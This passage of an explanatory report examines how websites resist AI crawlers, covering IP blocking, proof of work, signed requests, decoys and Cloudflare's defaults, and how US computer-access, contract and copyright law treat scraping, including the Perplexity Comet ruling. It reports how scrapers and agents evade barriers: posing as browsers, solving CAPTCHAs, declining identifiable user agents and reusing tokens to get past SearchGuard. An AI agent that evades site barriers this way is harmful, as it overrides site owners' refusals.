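| Proof of work (a small computing task before the page loads) | Programs that don't run scripts | A short wait for readers | Readers with scripts turned off or slow phones, archives |
| Signed requests | Impostors using a known crawler's name | Software to check signatures | Operators without a registered key, if the site refuses unsigned bots |
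| Login | Anonymous visitors | Casual readers and search traffic | Anyone without an account, including archives |
| Decoy or poisoned pages | Nothing directly; they waste a crawler's time or spoil its haul | Making and serving the pages | People mistaken for crawlers, who receive false text |

Many popular sites already block AI crawlers by name. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites, first as an ordinary Chrome browser and then under two of Anthropic's crawler names. At least 1,433 sites, or 14 per cent, served the browser but blocked the crawler names. Only 35 of those sites also refused the two names in robots.txt, so studies that count refusals in robots.txt miss nearly all of these blocks.

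Small organisations often block crawlers by IP address because the traffic itself hurts them. AI crawlers tend to request pages that people rarely read. Chen and colleagues note a report from Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, that its central servers have to handle these requests because the copies it keeps close to readers don't include those pages. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) describes the Community Science Institute, which publishes its data for anyone to use but has to block AI crawlers because they slow the site for people. The Logrip software searches the server's logs for visits that look automated. It blocks those addresses first and then, if the pattern continues, whole ranges of neighbouring ones.

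Blocking networks suits crawlers that run in data centres, where few human readers share the addresses. It would work badly against xAI's program. Chen and colleagues checked 100 of its requests by hand and traced only 38 to hosting companies. Blocking the networks behind the other 62 would probably shut out ordinary internet customers too.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) compares several barriers by testing them against automated tools. Anubis, a proof-of-work program, stopped simple bots that download pages without running scripts, but Cloudflare's Bot Fight Mode setting did not. Tools that control a real browser got stuck when one of two CAPTCHA services flagged the visit and presented a test. Combining several barriers stopped most of the tools.

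CAPTCHAs may not keep crawlers out for much longer. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (2025) argues that AI models that can see and reason have undermined the premise of CAPTCHAs, which is that people can solve puzzles machines can't. Ordinary automation tools have no way to solve a picture puzzle, but an AI agent may be able to. As agents get better and cheaper, harder puzzles are likely to exclude more people than programs.

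Proof of work makes a visitor's computer solve a puzzle before it loads a page, rather than trying to tell people from machines. If each page requires one second of computing, a reader hardly notices, but a crawler needs about 280 hours of processor time to fetch a million pages. A developer can rent that much for perhaps 15 dollars, or less if solving one puzzle admits the crawler to several pages. The method therefore protects a small server from carelessly run bots much better than it protects valuable text from a company that wants it.

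A signed request proves who sent it, which a user agent cannot do. The crawler's operator creates a pair of matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The crawler signs each request with the secret key, and the site checks the signature against the published key. Signing doesn't expose a crawler that poses as a person, because a person's browser doesn't sign requests either. It helps only if sites treat unsigned traffic with more suspicion, which burdens small or privacy-minded operators.

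A login is the most thorough barrier in the table, but it also keeps out search engines and casual readers, so it suits a subscription newspaper better than a shop or a public body. Account holders can still copy whatever they can open, so the site also has to watch for accounts that open far more pages than a person could read.

Instead of blocking a crawler, a site can use decoys, letting it in and feeding it worthless material. Cloudflare's Labyrinth, for example, serves fake pages to crawlers it has detected. This works only if the site recognises the crawler, and a developer's quality filters may discard the fake text before training. Artists can use Glaze and Nightshade, which alter pictures in ways meant to make them useless or harmful as training material. The alterations are part of the file, so the protection still applies when the picture appears on sites the artist doesn't control.

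Decoys can also mislead people. In the experiment by Seiden and colleagues, chatbots answered questions about a site with invented details that had been served to a crawler. The researchers intended this, but a shop that mistook a search crawler for a scraper and fed it false opening hours would misinform its own customers.

### Cloudflare's defaults and prices

Few site owners will set up these defences themselves, so network companies' choices matter a great deal. More than 20 per cent of web domains use Cloudflare, which can refuse a crawler before it reaches the site. The company already offered a one-click AI block in 2024. Liu and colleagues tested it and found that it covered 17 AI crawler names, which Cloudflare did not list for its customers. Of the 1,875 popular sites whose setting they could determine, 107 (5.7 per cent) had switched it on.

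In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that it would change its default settings for AI crawlers. Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* divides these crawlers by purpose into search, training and "agent", which covers programs acting for a user in real time. From 15 September, new domains would by default block training and agent crawlers on pages with adverts and admit search crawlers everywhere. Existing customers with free accounts would move to the same settings unless they opted out beforehand, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*. The reasoning is that a page with adverts earns money only when a person sees it.

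Since few site owners change defaults, this default should block far more crawling than the old button did. It is harder to say how much it keeps out of training data, because it works only on crawlers that Cloudflare can identify, and the large developers' training crawlers mostly obeyed robots.txt already. For those crawlers, the block mainly helps sites whose owners had never used robots.txt to refuse them.

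Cloudflare also lets sites charge crawlers through its pay-per-crawl scheme, introduced in July 2025 as a private trial. A site sets a price, and a crawler can include in its request the most its operator will pay. If that covers the price, the site serves the page, as SiliconANGLE's *New Cloudflare feature lets websites charge AI developers content access* (2025) explains. Crawlers must sign their requests so that nobody can read pages at another company's expense. Cloudflare's *AI Crawl Control* has since announced more flexible pricing for sites and a way for crawlers to look up prices automatically.

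Charging per visit is a poor match for how AI companies use pages. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each keep a fetched page and use it to answer other people's questions, so a publisher who charges per visit is paid once for many answers. A training crawler also needs only one copy. TechCentral.ie (2026) reports that in July 2026 Cloudflare said it would move to paying publishers by how often their work is used. That solves the problem in principle, but publishers cannot see how many answers draw on a stored copy, so someone inside or close to the AI company will have to count them.

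Independent testers have examined Cloudflare's blocking more than its payments, and their results for blocking are mixed. Whether publishers earn much will depend on how many AI companies would rather pay than skip the page or get its text elsewhere.

### When one crawler serves both search and AI

Googlebot collects pages for both Google's search results and its AI products, and a server can only admit or refuse it for both purposes. Liu and colleagues point out that blocking Googlebot at the server is therefore a poor substitute for robots.txt. Applebot presents the same problem on a smaller scale. A site that refuses Google-Extended in robots.txt stays in search, but Google can still use its pages in AI Overviews.

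Publishers have reason to dislike both options. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 US adults and nearly 69,000 Google searches from March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 15 per cent of visits without an AI summary. When a summary appeared, they clicked an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits and a source inside the summary in 1 per cent. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and searches that trigger a summary may differ from those that don't.

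Leaving search would do sites far more harm, but refusing AI crawlers alone also seems to reduce traffic. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who refused them in robots.txt lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks, PPC Land reports. The loss appeared in records of people's browsing, so a drop in bot visits does not fully explain it.

Under Cloudflare's September terms, a crawler that combines search with training is subject to the stricter of the two settings, so a site that blocks training also blocks Googlebot, Applebot and Microsoft's BingBot unless its owner exempts them. Lee and Becker want the companies to run a separate crawler for each purpose, and blocked pages across a fifth of the web's domains would give Google a reason to do so. Until it does, owners who keep the block risk having their pages drop out of search.

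Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has put the burden on Google instead. In October 2025 it decided that Google has "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to set rules for the company. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), dated 3 June, requires Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI and to explain clearly how it uses that content. Publishers, defined as anyone who puts content on the web for people in Britain, must be able to keep their pages out of AI Overviews and the chatbot-like AI Mode. After its consultation, the CMA added a right to refuse fine-tuning, the further training of a model after pretraining. Google must also credit its sources with clear links.

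Google has up to nine months, until early March 2027, to comply and must publish regular progress reports, according to Digital Watch's *UK CMA targets AI search content use in new Google conduct requirements*. Google told the CMA that controls for single pages were feasible but would take the full nine months, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*.

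These duties cover how Google uses pages, so Googlebot can still collect them, and publishers still have to trust Google to honour the setting. Unlike with robots.txt, a regulator can now act if Google doesn't. The rule will probably affect AI answers more than pretraining, which publishers could already refuse through Google-Extended. The European Commission has moved more slowly, opening an antitrust investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' content for its AI answers on unfair terms.

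### Archives and researchers

Defences against AI crawlers also block programs that have nothing to do with AI. An archive's crawler looks much like a training crawler to a server, because both request many pages, rarely return to the same one and never click an advert. A blanket refusal, a login or a puzzle can stop either. Unlike a lost search visit, the damage to an archive is permanent, because nobody can go back and save a page that has changed or disappeared. Brewster Kahle, the founder of the Internet Archive, also had a legal worry, and in July 2025 he wrote to the IETF's mailing list on AI preferences under the heading *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*.

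Some sites block researchers' programs altogether. Liu and colleagues had to exclude 1,487 of the 10,000 most popular sites because those sites blocked their software even when it identified itself as an ordinary browser. Other sites let the programs in but treat them differently from human visitors. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), which compares several kinds of crawler on 2,000 websites, cites earlier findings that common automation software changes what sites serve. A study of online tracking can therefore record fewer or different trackers than real visitors encounter, with no error message to alert the researchers.

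Sites that block Common Crawl's crawler are missing from its archive, and so from both the training data and the research that rely on it. Lawenda's undercount of Slovak opt-outs is one example of the effect on research.

Some AI companies put up the same barriers around their own services. Seiden and colleagues wrote scripts to question the chatbots in their study, but bot protection on some of the chatbots' websites blocked the scripts, so the researchers had to type those questions by hand.

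## Can US websites stop scraping through computer-access law or their terms of service?

A site that fails to keep a scraper out can still sue the scraper's operator. Copyright is the obvious claim, but platforms such as Reddit don't own what their users write, and copyright doesn't protect facts. US websites have therefore often relied on the federal anti-hacking statute and on state contract and property law.

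The hacking statute, the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes breaking into other people's computers a crime and lets victims sue. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) sets out what a website must prove in a civil case. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a computer, either without authorization or by exceeding the access it had, and obtained information from a "protected computer", which in practice means almost any machine on the internet. The website must also have lost at least $5,000 within a year. A large company can usually reach that sum by counting what it spent investigating and blocking the visits, so authorization is usually the hard question.

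Authorization is hard to define for a public web page. A newspaper's server sends a public article to anyone who requests it. If the newspaper's terms of service forbid robots and a robot requests the article anyway, the visit is unwelcome but doesn't look much like a break-in. If a court treated it as one, many ordinary breaches of a website's terms would also become potential federal crimes.

### Van Buren and hiQ

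The Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held that he had not violated the CFAA. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as restricted files or databases. Using information they are allowed to see does not count, even if their purpose is forbidden. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but it left open whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

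The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this reasoning to scraping in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*. hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions of which employees might leave. In 2017, LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease and desist letter and tried to block its programs, and hiQ sued to keep its access. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ in 2019 and again in April 2022, after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider the case in light of *Van Buren*. The court read access "without authorization" as applying only to pages that people need permission to open. Because anyone can open a public profile, it reasoned, visiting one after receiving LinkedIn's letter was not hacking.

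The appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, so the court decided only that hiQ had raised serious questions about the statute. Ropes & Gray nonetheless treat the ruling as binding in the Ninth Circuit, where many leading AI developers are based. Courts elsewhere need not follow it.

hiQ still lost the case. In November 2022 the district court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's User Agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The parties ended the dispute the next month with a consent judgment, which awarded LinkedIn $500,000 and permanently barred hiQ from scraping the site. Because the parties agreed on those terms, the sum is a negotiated figure and not a court's valuation of the profiles. But the outcome is a warning to anyone who reads hiQ as permission to scrape, since a company can win on the hacking statute and then lose on the contract.

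Websites have a stronger claim under the CFAA when data is behind a login. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a Ninth Circuit case, Power Ventures used its customers' passwords to gather their social media accounts in one place, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the result is that a platform can revoke an outsider's access even when users have willingly shared their passwords, and access after a cease and desist letter is unauthorized.

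### The ruling on Perplexity's browsing agent

In 2026 the Ninth Circuit had to apply these cases to an AI agent. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, offers a browser called Comet. Comet runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop for the user. When asked to find an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next.

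Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a user agent that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease and desist letter, then sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026, the district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Amazon had not authorized the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted.

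The Ninth Circuit vacated that order on 4 August 2026, in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) follows the reasoning step by step:

1. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The browser on the user's computer requests each page, and Perplexity receives only what the Assistant sends it afterwards.
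2. Perplexity does not use the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers either. The user enters them, with the Assistant's help.
3. The Assistant cannot be the one who enters, because the statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer. That word means a person, and the Assistant is a tool, "however advanced" it may be.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. On Amazon's theory, shoppers who used the Assistant might also have committed a crime. The California claim failed too. State law defines access more broadly than federal law does, but it also requires a person who gains access or causes it.

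On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit goes back to the district court.

The judges limited their holding to the word "access" and to how this product works. They did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and they noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but notes that it did not overturn Power Ventures, as some had hoped it would. In a comment on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman is less comfortable. If a company does enough to help its users, a court may treat the company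 as the one acting, and nobody yet knows how much help that would take.

The ruling gives training crawlers little protection. GPTBot and ClaudeBot request pages from machines their operators control, so the operators clearly access the site. ChatGPT-User and similar programs act on a user's request but also fetch pages from the company's machines, and the law firm Ropes & Gray thinks a court could rule differently on a tool that contacts the site directly in this way.

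The decision may matter more for text that reaches a developer through its customers. A district court had already held, in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), that a browser extension did not "access" Facebook when it passively collected data that Facebook had sent to the user's computer. An AI browser can see whatever its user sees, including pages behind a login. The reasoning in both cases suggests that if the browser's maker kept those pages and trained a model on them, it would not have accessed the site's computers. Amazon's lawsuit was not about training, so the court had no reason to consider this question.

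| Situation | Likely position under the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|
| A crawler copies public pages, even after a letter telling it to stop | No violation (hiQ) |
| An outside company enters members' accounts with their passwords after the site has told it to stop | Violation (Power Ventures) |
| An account holder opens pages the account allows, but for a purpose the terms forbid | No violation for the purpose alone (Van Buren) |
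| An account holder's own browser opens the pages with an AI agent's help | The agent's maker does not "access" the site (Perplexity) |
| A crawler solves a CAPTCHA to reach a page that needs no account | Unsettled |

### When do website terms become a contract?

Terms of service bind a visitor only if the visitor agrees to them. US courts generally look for notice and assent. Notice means that the visitor knew of the terms or that the site displayed them clearly enough for a reasonable person to see. Assent means some act that shows agreement.

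Someone who clicks a button to open an account, after seeing a notice that doing so means accepting the terms, has usually made a contract, even if they didn't read the terms. Browsing a site is much weaker evidence of agreement. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce terms linked at the bottom of every page because the bookseller had not required the customer to do anything to accept them and could not show that he knew of them.

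A website's terms may bind a crawler's operator who knows them, even if nobody clicked to accept them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio's software sent repeated queries to a database of domain owners, and each answer came with conditions on using the data. The federal appeals court in New York held Verio to those conditions because it knew them and kept sending queries. A newspaper could try to put an AI developer in the same position by sending it the terms in a letter. The developer could then no longer claim not to know them, but it could still deny that it ever agreed to them. Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and scraping tools, made that argument against the social network X. It told the court that contract law "enforces agreements, not one-sided demands", according to Courthouse News.

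Goldman argues that if courts enforced every condition a site posted, people could incur serious liability by visiting pages without first checking whether they were allowed to. But Goldman also finds it odd for a legal system to ignore a refusal as clear as the one Amazon gave Perplexity.

Even someone who has accepted a site's terms may be free to scrape it while logged out. Meta sued Bright Data, which had held Facebook and Instagram accounts, for scraping both sites. In January 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Bright Data summary judgment, deciding the claim without a trial (*Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd*). Meta's terms governed the "use" of Facebook and Instagram, which the judge read as use by someone with an account. According to Proskauer, the law firm that represented Bright Data, the terms therefore did not prohibit logged-out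 scraping of public data. Meta dropped the rest of its lawsuit the following month, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

The decision depended on the wording of Meta's terms, and other sites can write theirs to cover visitors without accounts. But these visitors have not clicked to accept the terms, so the site would have to prove that they knew or should have known of the terms and agreed to them. Copyright law may also preempt the site's contract claim.

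### When copyright law displaces the terms

Federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, some state-law claims. Section 301 of the Copyright Act bars a state claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the state right is equivalent to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to make copies. A claim survives this test if it requires an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Courts also apply a separate doctrine, conflict preemption, which bars state claims that would obstruct the purposes of federal law.

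In May 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed X's complaint in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, rejecting most of the case because X's terms of service conflicted with copyright law. People who post on X keep the copyright in their posts and give X only a licence. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) explains why Judge William Alsup would not let X use its terms to stop others from copying those posts. The terms claimed much the same rights that copyright gives an owner. Enforcing them would in effect have let X run what the judge called its own "private copyright system". X could have blocked copying that copyright law permits as fair use, and controlled material such as very short comments, which may have no copyright protection at all.

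Judge Alsup accepted that a claim could survive if it served a substantial state interest outside copyright, such as privacy. X later amended its complaint, and in November 2024 he let it pursue claims about access to its servers but again rejected its claims about copied posts, as MLex's *California federal judge limits X Corp. data-scraping case to claims over access* (2024) reports. Bright Data counterclaimed that X had monopolised the market for such data. In April 2025 the court largely refused to dismiss those counterclaims, according to Law360's running record of the case, *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2023).

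The ruling is a serious obstacle for platforms that want to control training data through their terms. It matters less to the newspaper, which owns the copyright in its flood article and can sue for infringement. The newspaper gains little from a contract claim that only forbids copying, because copyright law is most likely to displace that kind of claim.

### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic, the most direct test of these theories against an AI developer, makes five claims under California law:

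- **Breach of contract:** Anthropic broke Reddit's user agreement, which prohibits commercial scraping.
- **Unjust enrichment:** Anthropic unfairly kept a benefit it had gained at Reddit's expense.
- **Trespass to chattels:** Anthropic's bots interfered with Reddit's servers.
- **Tortious interference:** Anthropic disrupted the contracts between Reddit and its users.
- **Unfair competition:** Anthropic violated California's statute on unlawful and unfair business practices.

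Reddit filed its case against Anthropic in a state court in San Francisco. In July 2025 Anthropic moved it to federal court, arguing that it was a copyright case and so belonged there. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* reports that Anthropic argued there was "no qualitative difference" between Reddit's claims and copyright claims. The choice of claims matters a great deal to the outcome because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract.

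Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to state court in an order entered on 30 March 2026. Reddit's content probably met the first condition of the section 301 test, since posts and comments are the kind of material copyright covers. But she found that none of the five claims met the second, because each involved more than copying (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*).

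The extra element in the contract claim was a set of obligations that copyright law does not impose, including a ban on impairing Reddit's technical infrastructure. The unjust enrichment and trespass claims survived because Reddit alleged that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic, PBC* (2026) explains that the interference claim depended on Reddit's allegation that Anthropic got past the measures that enforce the privacy protections Reddit has promised its users.

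This reasoning is hard to reconcile with Judge Alsup's. Both judges sit in the same federal district, and both cases involve a platform that does not own its users' posts. However, Reddit built its case around privacy and server access, which Judge Alsup had left open. Judge Thompson was also answering a different question, whether the claims belonged in federal court. Reddit (2026) stressed this in its motion, distinguishing complete preemption, which can move a case to federal court, from ordinary preemption, which is a defence against the claim itself. Conflict preemption is a form of ordinary preemption, so Anthropic can still use Judge Alsup's argument in state court.

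The remand order settled only that the case would continue in state court, though parts of it read as though Reddit had already won. Judge Thompson wrote that the court "finds" Anthropic bound by the user agreement, and that Reddit had proved deliberate disruption of its contracts with users. But Anthropic had not yet had to answer the allegations with evidence. It also had to show that the case belonged in federal court, with any doubt counting against it. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer agreed with the judge that the user agreement allows bots but forbids scraping. He did not concede that Anthropic had accepted the agreement, and called Reddit's theory "an allegation of a bargain".

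Anthropic has since raised preemption again in state court through a demurrer, a motion arguing that a complaint fails legally even if its factual claims are true. Judge Harold Kahn heard the motion on 12 August 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Miller (2026) reports in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* that the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but did not indicate how he would rule.

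The answer may also depend on the court. In a separate case against Perplexity and SerpApi, a company that sells search results, a federal judge in New York dismissed Reddit's unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims as preempted (Mealey's, *Judge: Perplexity, SerpApi Must Face Reddit's AI Scraping Claims*, 2026).

### Trespass and proof of harm

Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interference with someone's movable property. In scraping cases, the property is the server. In the leading California case, *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee had sent emails criticizing the company to thousands of its staff. The state's supreme court ruled for him because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their operation. Intel's objection to the messages and the time its employees spent reading them were not enough to support the claim.

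X's first complaint failed this test. It alleged that scraping reduced the server capacity available to real users, but Judge Alsup did not accept this as an injury, as Zyte's *Judge dismisses X's lawsuit against Bright Data (for now)* explains. X then alleged in much more detail that scrapers hit certain parts of the service far more heavily than people do, that this caused occasional server failures and a "glitchy, lagged user experience", and that only millions of dollars of extra capacity had prevented something worse. The judge held that this sufficiently alleged harm, according to MediaPost's *X Corp. Can Revive Scraping Battle With Bright Data, Judge Rules*, though X would still have had to prove it.

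Small sites probably suffer this kind of harm more often than large ones, but they are less able to prove it. The owner has to link a particular defendant to the damage, and ten crawlers may together bring down a site that none of them could have brought down alone. X alleged that Bright Data was a "substantial source" of its scraping traffic, but the Community Science Institute would struggle to show the same about any one crawler, especially one that posed as a browser.

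Trespass law also protects the server rather than the text on it. A developer that spreads its requests over a month can copy an entire newspaper without slowing the site. A successful claim would therefore push developers to reduce the load their crawlers put on sites, but it wouldn't necessarily keep any article out of a model.

### What could a website win?

| Claim | Who can sue | Money available |
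|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Anyone who suffers a qualifying loss from a violation | Economic losses, such as the cost of responding to the intrusion |
| Breach of contract | A party to the terms | The loss the breach caused, or a reasonable sum fixed in the terms |
| Trespass to chattels | The owner of the servers | The cost of the damage or lost capacity |
| Tortious interference | A party to the contract that the defendant disrupted | The resulting loss, and sometimes punitive damages |
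| Unjust enrichment | Whoever supplied the benefit | The value of the benefit |
| Unfair competition (California) | Someone who lost money or property | Repayment of what the defendant took, but no damages |

The middle column mostly omits the people who wrote the text. A Reddit user has a contract with Reddit, not with Anthropic, and doesn't own Reddit's servers. Users have to hope that the platform's interests match their own, which is doubtful when the platform sells licences to their posts.

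An AI developer would probably owe little in damages under the CFAA or trespass law. In Van Buren, the Supreme Court said that the CFAA's definition of loss focuses on technological harm, such as corrupted files, so a missed licence fee probably doesn't count. Contract and unjust enrichment claims offer more, because Reddit can point to the prices that other AI companies pay for its data. But asking for the price of a licence to copy makes a claim look more like a copyright claim, which helps the developer argue that federal copyright law preempts it. X has tried to avoid disputes about value by setting damages in its terms at $15,000 for every million posts that someone collects in a day above a set limit. A court would enforce such a clause only if it considered the sum a reasonable estimate of the harm and not a penalty.

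An injunction could matter more to a website than damages. Under most of these claims, a court can order a developer to stop visiting a site, and it might also order the developer to delete the copies it holds. Reddit has asked for an order to stop Anthropic from using its content. It is much less certain that such an order could apply to a trained model, and none of the rulings described here tested this. Claude contains no file of Reddit's text to delete, so a judge would have to make Anthropic withdraw the model or train a new one, and would weigh the cost of either against an injury that damages might compensate. The developer could also object that an order against a model for what it learned from copied posts is in effect a copyright remedy.

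An order to stop scraping and delete stored copies is more plausible, and it would affect the developer's next model. But a contract binds only its parties. Even if the newspaper won such an order by proving that OpenAI had accepted its terms, another developer could still download the flood article from Common Crawl's archive without visiting the newspaper's site or seeing its terms. The newspaper would have no contract with that developer and no unauthorized access to complain of, so it would have to rely on copyright.

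## When does US copyright law limit scraping for training?

Copyright law gives the newspaper two separate claims. It can sue for infringement because the developer copied the flood article without permission. The newspaper can also sue for circumvention under section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) if the crawler got past a technical measure protecting the article.

Developers defend against infringement claims by invoking fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. That defence may not help against a circumvention claim. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a circumvention claim doesn't require a link to infringement, and it left open whether fair use could be a defence. The Federal Circuit, another appeals court, had required a link. A developer in California could therefore establish that training was fair use and still owe damages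 for bypassing a CAPTCHA to collect the data.

### What counts as circumvention

A website that sues under section 1201(a) has to show four things:

1. Copyright protects the work behind the measure.
2. The measure "effectively controls access" to the work. In its ordinary operation, a visitor must supply some information, or go through some process or treatment, to reach the work.
3. The measure operates with the copyright owner's authority.
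4. The defendant circumvented the measure without that authority, for example by decrypting the work or by avoiding, bypassing or disabling the measure.

A password on a subscriber's article passes easily. Barriers on pages that anyone can read are harder to fit into this test.

Section 1201 also covers people who supply circumvention tools. Section 1201(a)(2) covers tools that defeat access controls, and section 1201(b) covers tools that defeat limits on what people can do with a work once they have it. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*. If each automated request counts as an act, damages for 50,000 requests would be at least $10 million.

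### Robots.txt and the lawn

Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, Mashable, PCMag and other sites, mostly without paywalls, tried to use section 1201 to enforce robots.txt. It alleged that GPTBot copied its articles even though its robots.txt files disallowed the crawler. Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed the claim in December 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025).

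He reasoned that robots.txt, like a "keep off the grass" sign, does not control access, because a crawler needs no information or process to fetch the page. He added that even if the file did control access, ignoring it would not be circumvention, which takes an affirmative act comparable to decrypting a work or breaking into a computer. Three days later he refused to let Ziff Davis amend the claim, according to *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* on Eric Goldman's blog.

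Ziff Davis had relied on *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding*, a 2007 decision from Pennsylvania that treated a robots.txt file as an access control. But in that case the file stopped people from viewing old copies of a website in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection. Judge Stein found nothing similar in OpenAI's case. The comparison suggests that a site owner is better off configuring the server to refuse the crawlers named in robots.txt. It also suggests that section 1201 gives little protection to paywalls that rely on a script in the reader's browser, since a crawler that doesn't run the script has no barrier to get past.

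Goldman's blog points out that the ruling rests on the wording of section 1201 and does not decide whether robots.txt matters in trespass or computer-access cases, though a scraper would certainly cite it in those cases. The ruling also did not end Ziff Davis's lawsuit, because OpenAI had not asked the judge to dismiss the claims that it infringed copyright by training on the articles and by reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers.

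### Two rulings on SearchGuard

In July 2026, two judges ruled eleven days apart on the same real barrier, Google's SearchGuard. Google introduced it in January 2025 to keep automated programs away from its search results. When a query arrives from an unfamiliar source, SearchGuard sends a script that requests information about the browser and its user. An ordinary browser responds without the user noticing, but most automated systems can't. SerpApi, a company with about 42 staff that sells copies of Google's results, allegedly got around SearchGuard by making its queries look human and by passing one browser's authorization to other browsers that had never solved the script's challenge.

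Google sued SerpApi in California in December 2025. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, its general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), presented the case as a defence of websites and rightsholders whose content appears in search results. Google doesn't own most of that content, which was a difficulty for its case.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's complaint on 20 July 2026 for two reasons, according to PPC Land. First, Google had described its results as compilations of public information, "often" accompanied by a Knowledge Panel (a box of facts and pictures) that "may contain some copyrighted content". Section 1201 does not protect pages without copyrighted content, so she permanently dismissed the part of the case that concerned them. Second, for pages with licensed pictures, Google had to show that SearchGuard operated with the authority of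 the pictures' owners. Google mentioned its licences but alleged nothing about their terms, and the judge let it try again on this part. She rejected SerpApi's arguments that only copyright owners may sue and that it had not circumvented anything.

Google refiled on 10 August without its theories about Shopping and Maps. The new complaint depended on licences that no outsider had read, which *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts* (Rijo, 2026) treats as its weak point. The judge dismissed this version too, on 9 November, according to *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (Novaknown, 2026). *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that she wanted details of the licences, the ownership and the particular content, and that she did not declare SerpApi's scraping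 lawful. Google had until 30 November to file again or lose the case permanently. It is unclear whether Google refiled.

Supplying those details could embarrass Google, because it may have to admit how much of the material in its search results it shows without a licence (Stan, 2026, *Court tosses Google's DMCA suit against scraper SerpApi*).

Reddit fared better in New York, where it sued SerpApi, two other scraping companies and Perplexity in October 2025. Its complaint alleges that the three scrapers took Reddit's content from Google's results because they could not get it from Reddit, and that they did so on almost three billion results pages in two weeks of July 2025 (Reddit, 2025). Perplexity allegedly used SerpApi's tool to fill a database from which it composes answers, so the case concerns retrieval, not training.

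On 31 July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let the main circumvention claims proceed against SerpApi and Perplexity. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) sets out his reasoning:

- **Protected work.** Some snippets of Reddit posts are probably creative enough for copyright. The rule that denies protection to short phrases concerns names and slogans of one to four words, and these excerpts ran to several sentences.
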